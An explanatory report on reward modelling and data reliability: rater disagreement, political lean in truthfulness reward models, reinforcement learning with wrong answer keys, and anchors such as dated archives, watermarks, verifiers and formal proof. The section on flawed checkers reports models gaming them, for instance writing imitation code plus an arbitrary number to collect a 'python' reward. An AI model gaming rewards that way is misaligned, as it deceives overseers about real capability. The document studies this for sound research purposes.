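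Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models can recognize pairs of responses on which raters disagree. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels scored 0.46 and 0.48 on two datasets. A model that predicts both a mean and a spread for each response's reward scored 0.62 and 0.58, so it still missed much of the disagreement.

Comparisons also leave the size of the spread undetermined, because doubling every mean and every spread in the formula changes none of the probabilities. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* and prove that two coarse quality labels per answer solve the problem. For instance, raters could say whether an answer is better than "bad" and whether it is "good", with thresholds at 0 and 2 on the reward scale. If 84 percent say yes to the first question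 and 16 percent to the second, the mean and the spread are both 1. If the shares are 69 and 31 percent, the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2. In their experiments, they took these labels from other reward models and AI judges, whose biases could affect the result.

Like a soft label, a wide spread tells a developer that raters disagree, but not who is right.

### Why did "truthful" reward models lean left?

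A reward model trained on facts instead of preferences can still favor left-leaning statements. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes on each of four datasets of true and false answers, including FEVER, the benchmark based on Wikipedia. They then used the models to score 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics. The models had at most 6.9 billion parameters and are small and old by current standards. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the left-leaning statements had the higher average reward, and the difference was usually bigger for larger models. Three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left.

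Obvious political content and simple wording patterns in the datasets explain little of this lean, although subtler patterns could remain. Fulay and colleagues found political content in about 2 percent of one dataset and less than 1 percent of the others, and removed it before training. To check whether wording could explain the lean, they also trained a very simple model that counts three-word sequences. It reproduced the lean on the dataset of AI-written facts, but not on the other three.

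The lean might also come from the base model, the pretrained language model that developers turn into a reward model. The best evidence that this can happen is in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. Models based on Meta's Llama gave relatively high rewards to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those based on Google's Gemma gave them to words about love and relationships. Of two models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, one ranked "Freedom" first and the other "Love".

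The researchers found the same difference in the word probabilities of the original pretrained models. They then trained their own Llama and Gemma reward models with identical data and settings. The difference was largest at the start of training and then shrank, but in one run it stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Largely removing it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and even then models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the Llama and Gemma models.

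This makes the base model a plausible source of the political lean, especially as one of Fulay and colleagues' datasets had only 4,000 statements. But Christian and colleagues did not measure left-right lean or test Pythia. Fulay and colleagues also cite earlier research in which base models leaned somewhat right and moved left after fine-tuning. If Pythia was like those models, the reward models did not simply inherit their lean from it.

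The test statements are another possible source, because GPT-3.5 wrote them all. It may have made the left-leaning ones more polished or more careful, and a reward model could have responded to that. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used a different test, comparing seven reward models with American survey answers. Two of the seven were public models that Fulay and colleagues had also tested. As a group, the models most closely matched people from the South and people with less formal education, which one would not expect if the models simply shared left-wing opinions.

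Finally, left-leaning statements might contain more established facts, at least on some topics. A reward model that had learned to recognize truth would then score them higher, and removing the lean would make it less accurate. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) goes further and argues that aligned models are bound to lean left. The results by topic do not fit a purely factual explanation well. In Fulay and colleagues' regression, left-leaning statements scored about 0.07 reward points higher on climate change, where scientific evidence bears directly on the dispute, but 0.23 higher on labor unions, where much depends on values. On taxation and the death penalty, right-leaning statements scored higher.

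*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) points out that tests like this mostly use opinions, so they cannot show whether a model misjudges facts. Researchers could separate the explanations by training three copies of the same base model, one with correct labels, one with random labels and one with true and false reversed. If the political lean remained with random labels, that would suggest it came from the base model or the test statements. If it reversed when the labels did, that would suggest it came from the truthfulness data or a real correlation. Repeating the test with statements written by people from both parties would show how much GPT-3.5's wording had contributed to the lean.

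## Can reinforcement learning tolerate wrong answer keys?

When a question has a recorded answer, developers can skip the reward model and compare the chatbot's answer with the answer key. This takes raters' opinions out of the reward, but it also trains the chatbot on any mistakes in the key. Researchers disagree about how much harm those mistakes do.

### How a checked answer becomes a reward

Training with verifiable rewards usually relies on group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. The model writes several answers to one question, and a checker gives each a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The program then calculates an advantage for each answer:

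advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 2 of 8 answers pass, each passing answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If all 8 pass or all 8 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Checkers make mistakes. Let TPR (the true positive rate) be the probability that a correct answer passes, and FPR (the false positive rate) the probability that a wrong one does. A model that is correct with probability *c* has an expected reward of

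TPR × *c* + FPR × (1 − *c*) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *c*

The reward therefore rises with accuracy only if TPR exceeds FPR. Suppose a checker passes 90 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. If the model's accuracy rises from 40 to 60 percent, its expected reward rises from 0.48 to 0.62. If the checker instead passes 50 percent of correct answers and 60 percent of wrong ones, the same improvement lowers the expected reward from 0.56 to 0.54, so training pushes the model toward wrong answers.

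Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, developed this condition into a theory of how accuracy changes during training. They write *J* for TPR − FPR. In the simplest version, the share *p* of wrong answers to a question changes at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = −η (*J*/σ) *p*²(1 − *p*)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only *J* can be negative, so its sign determines the direction. If *J* is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, and noise in the checker affects only how long this takes. Many developers also penalize a model for drifting too far from its original version. With that penalty, the theory predicts that noise lowers the final accuracy too.

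An experiment tested the theory on Qwen2.5-3B with 10,239 Python problems. Each problem's test results were treated as correct, and some were then randomly changed. Before training, the model solved 12.8 percent of a separate set of problems on its first attempt.

| Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | *J* | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
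| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction changed where the theory predicted. The collapse at −0.1 may be exaggerated, because the software also gave zero reward to answers over the length limit. Two checkers with the same *J* of 0.3 gave different results, which the formula can explain. At the starting accuracy, σ is about 0.19 for the checker whose only errors are rejecting correct answers and 0.44 for the one whose only errors are accepting wrong ones, so learning is initially more than twice as fast with the first. The experiment supports the prediction about direction, but it cannot show that noisy training eventually catches up, because training stopped after 1,410 steps with the scores still far apart.

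### Random errors and wrong keys

In that experiment, the checker's errors were random and varied from answer to answer, whereas a wrong key causes the same error every time. On a question with a wrong key, the correct answer never passes and the false answer in the key always does, so *J* cannot be positive for that question. If 10 of 100 keys are wrong, *J* can average about 0.9 or a little less over the dataset while ten questions still train the model toward false answers.

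The damage from a wrong answer key depends on how often the model already gives the key's false answer. Suppose the model writes 16 answers per question. If it gives the false answer 30 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of the 16 earns a reward is 99.7 percent. If it gives that answer once in 1,000 attempts, the chance is only 1.6 percent, so usually all 16 fail and the model learns nothing from the question.

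In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues studied checkers whose errors follow a pattern. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals. Moderate random errors mostly slowed learning. A checker that rejected every correct answer written in English also only slowed it, because one model, from the Qwen family, learned to answer in Chinese.

Wrongly accepting answers was more harmful. One checker passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another any answer containing "python". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports a final accuracy of 64.3 percent with the "Certainly" checker and 0.6 percent with the "python" checker, compared with 85.6 percent with a correct one. A model can start with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic, but to earn the "python" reward, it wrote imitation code followed by an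 arbitrary number.

Another checker accepted wrong answers close to the right one, and the trained models' accuracy stopped improving early. When Egashira and colleagues accepted only near misses that were too high, or only those that were too low, the checker made fewer errors at the start but the trained models did worse. The checker's average error rate was therefore a poor predictor of how much it harmed training.

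### The case for robustness

Shao, Li and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that a model could improve even when its rewards had nothing to do with correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems on which the model had scored 49.4 percent before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
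|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model had often given | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss have a *J* of zero, so they should teach a model nothing, and Rad and colleagues found that training on them produced a gain of only 0.6 points. Shao and colleagues attribute the larger gain to a habit from pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers, although it had no way to run it, and those answers were much more accurate than the rest. GRPO limits how far one update can change a word's probability, and Shao and colleagues argue that this limit, called clipping, favors whatever the model already tends to do. After training with random rewards, more than 90 percent of the model's answers contained code.

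They also found that the model could benefit from this habit without training. When they made it start each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from such rewards or got worse. In the 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues warn that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without a real improvement in capability.

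In a second study from 2025, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40 percent of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent without noise. But Gupta and Joshi note that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when only 30 percent were reversed. At that noise level, *J* is still 0.4, so the theory predicts slower learning, not collapse.

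### The case against

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked the supposedly wrong labels that Shao and colleagues had used. They sampled 20 and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the software had failed to recognize the same answer in a different notation.

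The researchers then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, and used a program and a second AI model to find labels that matched any of these answers. They removed the matching labels, 16.4 percent of the total, which left 12,769 problems. If 16.4 percent were the true share of correct labels, a sample of 20 would contain 8 or more correct ones only about 1 percent of the time, so some correct labels may have survived. But the researchers found no errors when they checked 100 of the second model's final judgments by hand.

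Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on the remaining wrong labels than when trained on correct ones, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on two sets of competition problems. Training on the wrong labels was no better than rewarding the answer's format alone. The average drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10 percent to 9.8 at 100 percent.

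During training, the model earned about 2.5 times as much reward from the wrong labels as from correct ones. The wrong labels came from the model's own earlier mistakes, so they were easy for it to match.

Keys made of random numbers between 1 and 1,000 did even more damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained version. This is surprising, since a model should rarely match such a key. One possible reason is that GRPO magnifies rare successes, so a few accidental matches can have large effects. If one answer in a group of 16 matches the key by chance, its advantage is 3.9.

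Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human mistakes. They found errors in 372 of 600 examples from a dataset that pairs English questions with database queries. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

### What explains the disagreement?

The two sides look closer when all the results are compared with training on correct data.

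| Study | Errors in the rewards | Model | Loss compared with correct data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | The model's own wrong answers, some of them actually correct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 5.0 points |
| Zhu and Kang | The same labels after cleaning | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.0 points |
| Lv and colleagues | Reversed rewards on 40% of questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.8 points |
| Zhu and Kang | Human errors in 62% of database examples | Five larger models | 5.7–12.1 points |

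Contaminated labels probably explain some of the difference between the first two rows, but training length may matter too. Shao and colleagues reported results after 300 steps, and Zhu and Kang trained for about 600. In the longer runs, the model trained on wrong labels peaked around step 200 and then declined, while the one trained on correct labels kept improving.

Much of the remaining conflict comes from how studies measured the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several studies, including *Spurious Rewards*, measured their gains from baselines that were too low. The 15-point gain from adding one sentence to the prompt supports this criticism. If a better prompt alone can produce much of the improvement, a 24-point rise is weak evidence that the model learned mathematics from wrong labels.

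Random rewards used no labels, so label contamination cannot explain their gains. The base model matters most in this case. Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have seen the test itself. In a study cited by Gupta and Joshi, it was given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest for 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. On a newer test that could not have leaked, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that this training makes Qwen models recall memorized answers. However, it treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterward, which would also count real improvement as leakage.

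Leakage is only part of the explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems to compare two versions of the same OLMo model, one of which had slightly more training on selected, task-focused data. Both learned from the same answers with the same random rewards. The version with more training gained 13.7 points on average, and the other gained 2.9. Random rewards can apparently bring out an ability that a model already has but seldom uses. Researchers still dispute whether clipping causes this. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also cites experiments in which random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes did harm.

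Zhu and Kang's results conflict with those of Lv and colleagues mostly because the two studies used different types of noise. Zhu and Kang's labels reward a specific mistake that the model already tends to make, whereas reversed rewards do not favor any one wrong answer. Wrong database queries caused similar losses in larger models from several companies, so the harm is not limited to mathematics. The evidence suggests that training can survive many random errors, but that consistent errors reduce accuracy roughly in proportion to their number.

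### Would the results hold for disputed facts?

None of these experiments used answer keys for disputed facts. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. There are several reasons to expect wrong keys to do more damage on factual questions.

Factual questions often have few possible answers. If the key to a yes-or-no question is wrong, every wrong answer passes and every correct one fails, so *J* is −1, the lowest possible value. In mathematics, a wrong key would still reject most wrong answers. Models learn less even from a correct key when there are few options. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) points out that a model can choose the right option after faulty reasoning and still earn the reward. On a yes-or-no question, half of blind guesses would pass.

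A popular falsehood is also likely to appear in a model's pretraining data. If the model already sometimes says that vaccines may cause autism, an answer key that marks this claim as correct can reinforce it. This case resembles Zhu and Kang's experiment with the model's own mistakes more than the experiments with random errors.

Correct keys on other questions may also protect a model less than they do in mathematics because, as in pretraining, a model cannot work out most facts from a general rule. The damage could therefore stay within one subject, where overall averages would hide it, as they do with biased preference labels.

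Correcting for the noise mathematically is unlikely to solve this. One method adjusts the rewards using the estimated share of wrong labels. When Zhu and Kang tested it with half the labels wrong, it did not consistently beat ordinary GRPO, even when given the exact share. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) explains that an older approach, which estimates how often each label turns into each other label, does not suit questions with an unlimited range of wrong answers. It could work for yes-or-no questions, but the developer would need to know that the errors were concentrated on vaccines, and could then simply correct the key.

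If a developer doubts the answer key for a question but cannot check it, leaving that question out of training is safer than guessing. The model then keeps the mixture of answers it learned in pretraining, while a wrong key would reward the false answer every time the model gave it.

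## How can models be anchored to reliable reference data?

An anchor is a source or check whose reliability does not depend on the model or the disputed data. Developers can use anchors when they choose training text, when a chatbot answers a question, and when they score the answer. Most anchors protect a model against one kind of dispute but leave it open to another.

### Text from before ChatGPT

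A developer can avoid synthetic text by training only on text recorded before November 2022. The date should come from a third party, such as a Common Crawl snapshot or a library catalog, because website owners can put any date on a page. The cutoff also excludes later propaganda, including most of the Pravda network's articles.

Printed books carry dates too. 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* reported in July 2026 that ISBNdb, which has a large book database, was advertising old printed books to AI developers as free of AI-generated text. ISBNdb soon removed the offer and said, in a statement reported by 404 Media, that it had never bought, scanned or sold a book.

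There is better evidence that AI developers buy books themselves. For 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*, reporters hid a tracking device in a book and followed it to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas. Employees there said their only work was cutting the bindings off books and scanning the pages. *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, according to court records, Anthropic also bought millions of books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Anthropic says it does not acquire or destroy rare or antiquarian books.

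Nobody has confirmed who is behind many other bulk orders. Inquisitr's *Used booksellers see mass orders for obscure titles as AI training suspected* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times report, describes booksellers in several countries who suspect AI companies but often cannot identify the buyer. Sataua describes an emailed request to Dutch booksellers for 3,001 titles, mostly academic books from 2020 and 2021. That list would suit a developer who wanted the most recent text from before ChatGPT, but the email did not mention AI, and the company that sent it did not explain its purpose.

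The drawback of old text is that it goes out of date. An archive that ends in 2022 lacks the large Danish study of aluminum in vaccines, which appeared in 2025. Old text also contains mistakes that were corrected later. A book from 2005 may present the 1998 paper that started the scare over vaccines and autism as a credible finding, although The Lancet retracted that paper in 2010.

Later text can also leak into an archive, for example through the modern introduction to a reprinted book. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested for leaks by asking models trained on historical text about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A model that knows about events after its cutoff has probably been trained on later text. The models' knowledge mostly stopped at their cutoffs, but this cannot rule out leaks, because a model may fail to recall an event that was in its training data.

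### Filtering out synthetic text

Developers who need newer text can try to remove the synthetic part with a detector. Detectors often misjudge single pages, so Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, proposed scoring whole batches of documents, called shards. Their tool, released in September, measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly phrases become rare, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. It then calculates how far a batch lies from typical human text:

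*s* = √((*f* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − μ))

Here *f* contains the three measurements for the batch, μ contains their averages in human text from before generative AI, and Σ describes how the measurements normally vary together. An unusual value counts for more if the measurement is normally stable, and two measurements that move together do not count twice. The filter needs a dated archive of older human text to calculate μ and Σ.

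The tests were very small. On 36 collections of 20 documents each, the score had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the share of contaminated text. Measuring vocabulary alone did better, at 0.97, because the contamination consisted of repetitive sentences that the researchers wrote by hand. Prose from a modern model would be much harder to detect. A simple threshold meant to flag 5 percent of clean text flagged 21 percent of legal, clinical and encyclopedic text. Setting the threshold on a separate sample brought the rate to between 4.4 and 6.7 percent in all six kinds of text.

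They then tested whether removing suspicious shards helped a small model learn eight invented facts from a collection that was 70 percent contaminated. Before any removal, the model recalled all eight facts in one version of the test and seven in the other, so there was little damage for filtering to repair. Recall did not change until the researchers removed 75 percent of the shards. By then the filter was deleting documents that contained the facts, and recall fell to six and five, respectively. The experiment shows a risk of over-pruning but provides no evidence that pruning improves a model.

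SynthSentry assumes that nobody is trying to fool it. Even a perfect version would keep a false human-written claim about vaccines and discard an accurate AI summary of the research.

### Provenance records and watermarks

Provenance is the record of where, when and by whom a piece of data was made. Good provenance would let developers identify a text's origin without guessing from its wording. For example, a publisher can add a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that no longer matches if anyone alters the text. A developer could then check that a page came from the CDC and had not changed since the agency signed it.

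Signed provenance records would expose a forged CDC page, but they would not settle the dispute over the real one. The agency itself rewrote its page on vaccines and autism, so both versions would have valid signatures. The records would still help a developer distinguish the two versions and date each one.

Dataset makers can also record their own decisions. The mushroom dataset, for instance, would be more useful if it still showed which species had unknown edibility. Myakala and colleagues' tool saves the threshold, the models used, the reasons for flagging each shard and the role of the person who approved the decision, so someone who disagrees with a removal can see how it happened.

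A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI company adds to text as its model writes. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model slightly favors one half. A 200-word text written by a human would contain about 100 words from the favored halves, give or take about 7, so a text of that length with 140 such words is almost certainly watermarked.

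Watermarks identify AI-generated text only from companies that use them, and rewording the text can remove them. Someone who runs an open-weight model can leave the watermark out. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text, especially since propagandists have the most reason to avoid one.

### Labeling documents by source

Putting a domain name before each document can make pretraining more efficient. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, full web addresses and topic labels that a model generated from the documents worked about as well as domain names, while suffixes such as .com or .gov worked much worse. The labels may therefore help mainly by grouping similar documents, rather than by indicating which sources to trust. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that several kinds of detailed label speed up training and that coarse ones do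 not, which revises an earlier result that only web addresses helped.

Labels can also teach a model which source to follow. *Taken out of context* (2023) fine-tuned models on conflicting descriptions of fictional chatbots from two news sources. The paper also included descriptions with no source in the training data, and defined a source's reliability as the share of these unsourced descriptions that matched its version. The models learned to repeat the more reliable source's version in every condition.

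"Reliable" in this experiment meant only that a source agreed with the unlabeled text, which could itself be wrong. Labels also need dates, because a site can change its position.

### Checking synthetic data before use

When developers add synthetic data on purpose, they can have a verifier accept or reject each example. The verifier may be a person, a program or another model. Suppose a share *p* of the synthetic answers is wrong, and the verifier keeps a share φ of the correct answers and a share ψ of the wrong ones. After filtering, correct answers outnumber wrong ones if (1 − *p*)φ is greater than *p*ψ, which is the same as

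*p* < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

Feng and colleagues proved that in an idealized problem with two classes and unlimited data, this condition determines whether a model trained on the filtered answers becomes perfectly accurate or gets every answer wrong.

| Correct answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Largest share of errors the verifier can handle |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 80% | 60% | 57% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
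| 30% | 90% | 25% |

An imperfect verifier can be very useful. In one experiment, a model had to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. The answer it ranked first among 50 candidates was correct 19.2 percent of the time, but at least one of the 50 was correct 60.4 percent of the time. A verifier could pick out correct answers that the model produced but did not rank first.

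More capable models are not always better verifiers. When Feng and colleagues filtered news summaries written by Llama 2, the newer Llama 3 gave worse results as the verifier than Llama 2 itself. A developer should therefore measure how many correct and wrong answers a verifier keeps.

Repeated filtering can also replace the model's errors with the verifier's. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu et al., 2025) studies verifiers that accept examples close to their prior beliefs. At first, filtering removed random errors. In one test, an image model that started with only 500 handwritten digits drew much clearer ones after 40 rounds, while the same model without a verifier got far worse. But the paper proves that in linear regression, the model eventually matches the verifier's beliefs, even if they are wrong. The verifier's strictness affects only how fast this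 happens.

Averages can hide this problem on disputed subjects. A verifier might keep 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones overall, but keep only 30 percent of correct answers and 90 percent of wrong ones about vaccines because it reproduces a common misconception. If 40 percent of the synthetic answers about vaccines were wrong, filtering would raise that share to 67 percent. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) also cites research on errors that remain even when the labels are perfectly verified. For example, the generator may write questions unlike those that people ask.

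### Retrieving from ranked sources

The developer of a chatbot that searches the web can rank sources by reliability, then either remove low-ranked pages or leave the model to weigh them.

Models are barely more swayed by reliable sources than by less reliable ones. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* attributed the same claim to pairs of real news sources that differed in reliability. Each of the 13 models tested, including GPT-5, changed its answer more for the more reliable source in only 51 or 52 percent of comparisons, where chance would give 50. Asking the models to rate each source first helped only slightly. Models also made better use of outside claims on subjects they already knew well, so retrieval may help least on subjects they know poorly.

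Other attempts have had similarly small effects. In *ConflictScore* (2026), a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 85.03 to 85.19 when the model judged how trustworthy its documents were before rewriting its answers. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, cites an experiment in which source labels raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 on another, for an overall gain of 0.6 points.

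These results support ranking pages before the model reads them. People will still dispute the ranking, as they dispute Wikipedia's list of reliable outlets. A ranking also fails if a highly ranked source changes its position for political reasons, or if a respected newspaper repeats a false claim.

### Attributing and dating answers

A chatbot can attribute a claim to its source instead of asserting it. For example, the statement "On its website, the CDC disputes the claim that vaccines do not cause autism" can be true even though the CDC's page is misleading. Attribution works well for questions about what somebody said, but it does not establish whether they were right.

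An answer can be faithful to its source and still wrong. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that correctly dates the publication of George Orwell's *1984* to 1949. A chatbot that cites it to say Orwell wrote the novel in 1949 is wrong, because he wrote it in 1948. Huang describes a similar problem with a passage that names the previous holder of an office. A model that gives that name when asked who holds the office today is faithful to the passage but wrong.

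Training a model to rely more on the documents it is given can make it less accurate if those documents contain errors. One method compares the model's predictions with and without a document and favors the words that the document makes more likely. If the document contains a wrong date, the method may boost that date the most.

Ma and colleagues trained a reward model to judge first whether each sentence matched its documents and then whether it was true. The model's F1 score for finding wrong sentences was 0.345, compared with 0.319 for a model trained to judge only correctness. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of wrong sentences a model finds with the share of its warnings that are right. Human annotators used web searches and reference works to decide which sentences were true, so the reward model could also learn the annotators' mistakes.

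Answers should also show when their sources were fetched. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tried to measure how often AI search services answer from an old copy of a web page. The researchers had a service read a page, then waited 20 minutes and asked it to quote a part that changes often. At the same time, they asked for the page at a slightly different address, which forced the service to fetch a new copy. They compared both answers with their own downloads. The test worked only for Anthropic, whose replies included the time it had fetched each page. With the other services, the researchers could not tell an outdated answer from a wrong one.

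The time a chatbot fetched a page doesn't show how old the page's claims are. A page fetched today may not have been updated for ten years, so the date of the page or study matters too.

### Declining to answer

A chatbot can abstain when the evidence does not settle a question, but most models rarely do so on their own. When Schuster and colleagues added "Can't be answered" as an option to their test with conflicting facts, eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10 percent, although nothing showed which fact was right. The highest probability was 59 percent, and it fell to 46 percent when the researchers named the invented sources.

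Ordinary benchmarks reward guessing, because they score a wrong answer no lower than "I don't know". Suppose a test instead gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −*k* for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), so it should answer only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer if the chance of being right is above |
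|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Another approach is to sample several answers from the model and abstain if they differ too much. This helps when a model is unsure, but a model that has firmly learned a falsehood will repeat it every time. Abstaining can also mislead users when the evidence is strong. If a chatbot abstained whenever its sources conflicted, a disinformation campaign could stop it from answering a settled question by publishing enough false pages.

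### Formal proof

In mathematics, a computer can check an answer without an answer key. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program verifies that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results, so readers don't need to trust the author.

OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model in October 2026. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* reports that about 45 percent of them came with computer-checkable proof code. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. A complete formal proof of the same theorem could not have contained that error, because the proof checker would have rejected the faulty step.

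Readers still have to trust that the code states the intended theorem. If a mathematician claims that a result holds for all numbers but the code covers only positive ones, the program can accept the proof even though it doesn't establish the claim. People still have to check the statement, but a short statement is much easier to check than a long proof.

### Forecasts scored by later events

Forecasting questions can test knowledge of the world without a stored answer key that models could memorize, because nobody knows the answer when the forecaster responds. A common penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. For example, someone who believes an event has a 70 percent chance can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70 percent and 0.30 for saying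 100 percent.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on questions from May to August 2026. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025. These results are good evidence that AI forecasting has improved, since the bots could not have found the outcomes in their training data.

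Forecasts still need an agreed source to resolve them. For example, a question might ask whether Russia will control the Ukrainian village of Volnoye on a certain date. If Russia's defense ministry says yes and Ukraine's says no, the platform must choose which source to use, and forecasters will then try to predict what that source reports. Neither forecasts nor formal proofs can settle most of the disputes that trouble AI developers.

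| Question | Formal proof | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Does this proof establish the theorem? | Yes | Not needed |
| Will Russia control Volnoye on a certain date? | No | Yes, with an agreed source |
| How many people did Australian police charge over the 2019–20 bushfires? | No | No, because it is in the past |
| Do vaccines cause autism? | No | Only through predictions about future studies |
| Who should own the Kuril Islands? | No | No |

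### One claim from training to testing

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to answer correctly when users ask whether childhood vaccines cause autism. Different anchors can help at each stage, but all of them require trusting someone.

| Stage | Anchor | Who has to be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The original studies, and copies of the CDC's page labeled with their dates | The researchers, and the archive that recorded the dates |
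| Synthetic data | A verifier tested separately on vaccine questions | The specialists who wrote those questions |
| Reinforcement learning | An answer key based on studies by independent teams | The specialists who judged the studies |
| Retrieval | Studies ranked above agency summaries | Whoever ranks the sources |
| Answer | The finding, with the CDC's position attributed and dated | The developer who wrote the rules for answers |
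| Testing | An answer key from a second group of specialists | That second group |

The model can learn from the dated copies of the CDC's page that the agency changed its position, but it needs the studies themselves to judge which position is right. The chatbot could answer that large studies have found no link, but that the CDC still disputed this on its page in July 2026. It should not abstain, because the CDC added no evidence of a link when it revised the page.

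A forecasting platform could ask whether Kennedy's research program will report a link by the end of 2027. If the question resolved "yes", that would show that the program had reported a link, but other teams would still have to check whether the finding was true.

Specialists make the main judgment at three of the six stages. If the developer used the same group for the verifier, the training key and the test key, a mistake by that group would enter the model and then count as correct in the test. A second group gives the developer a chance to notice the mistake, provided its members examine the studies themselves instead of copying the first group's conclusions.
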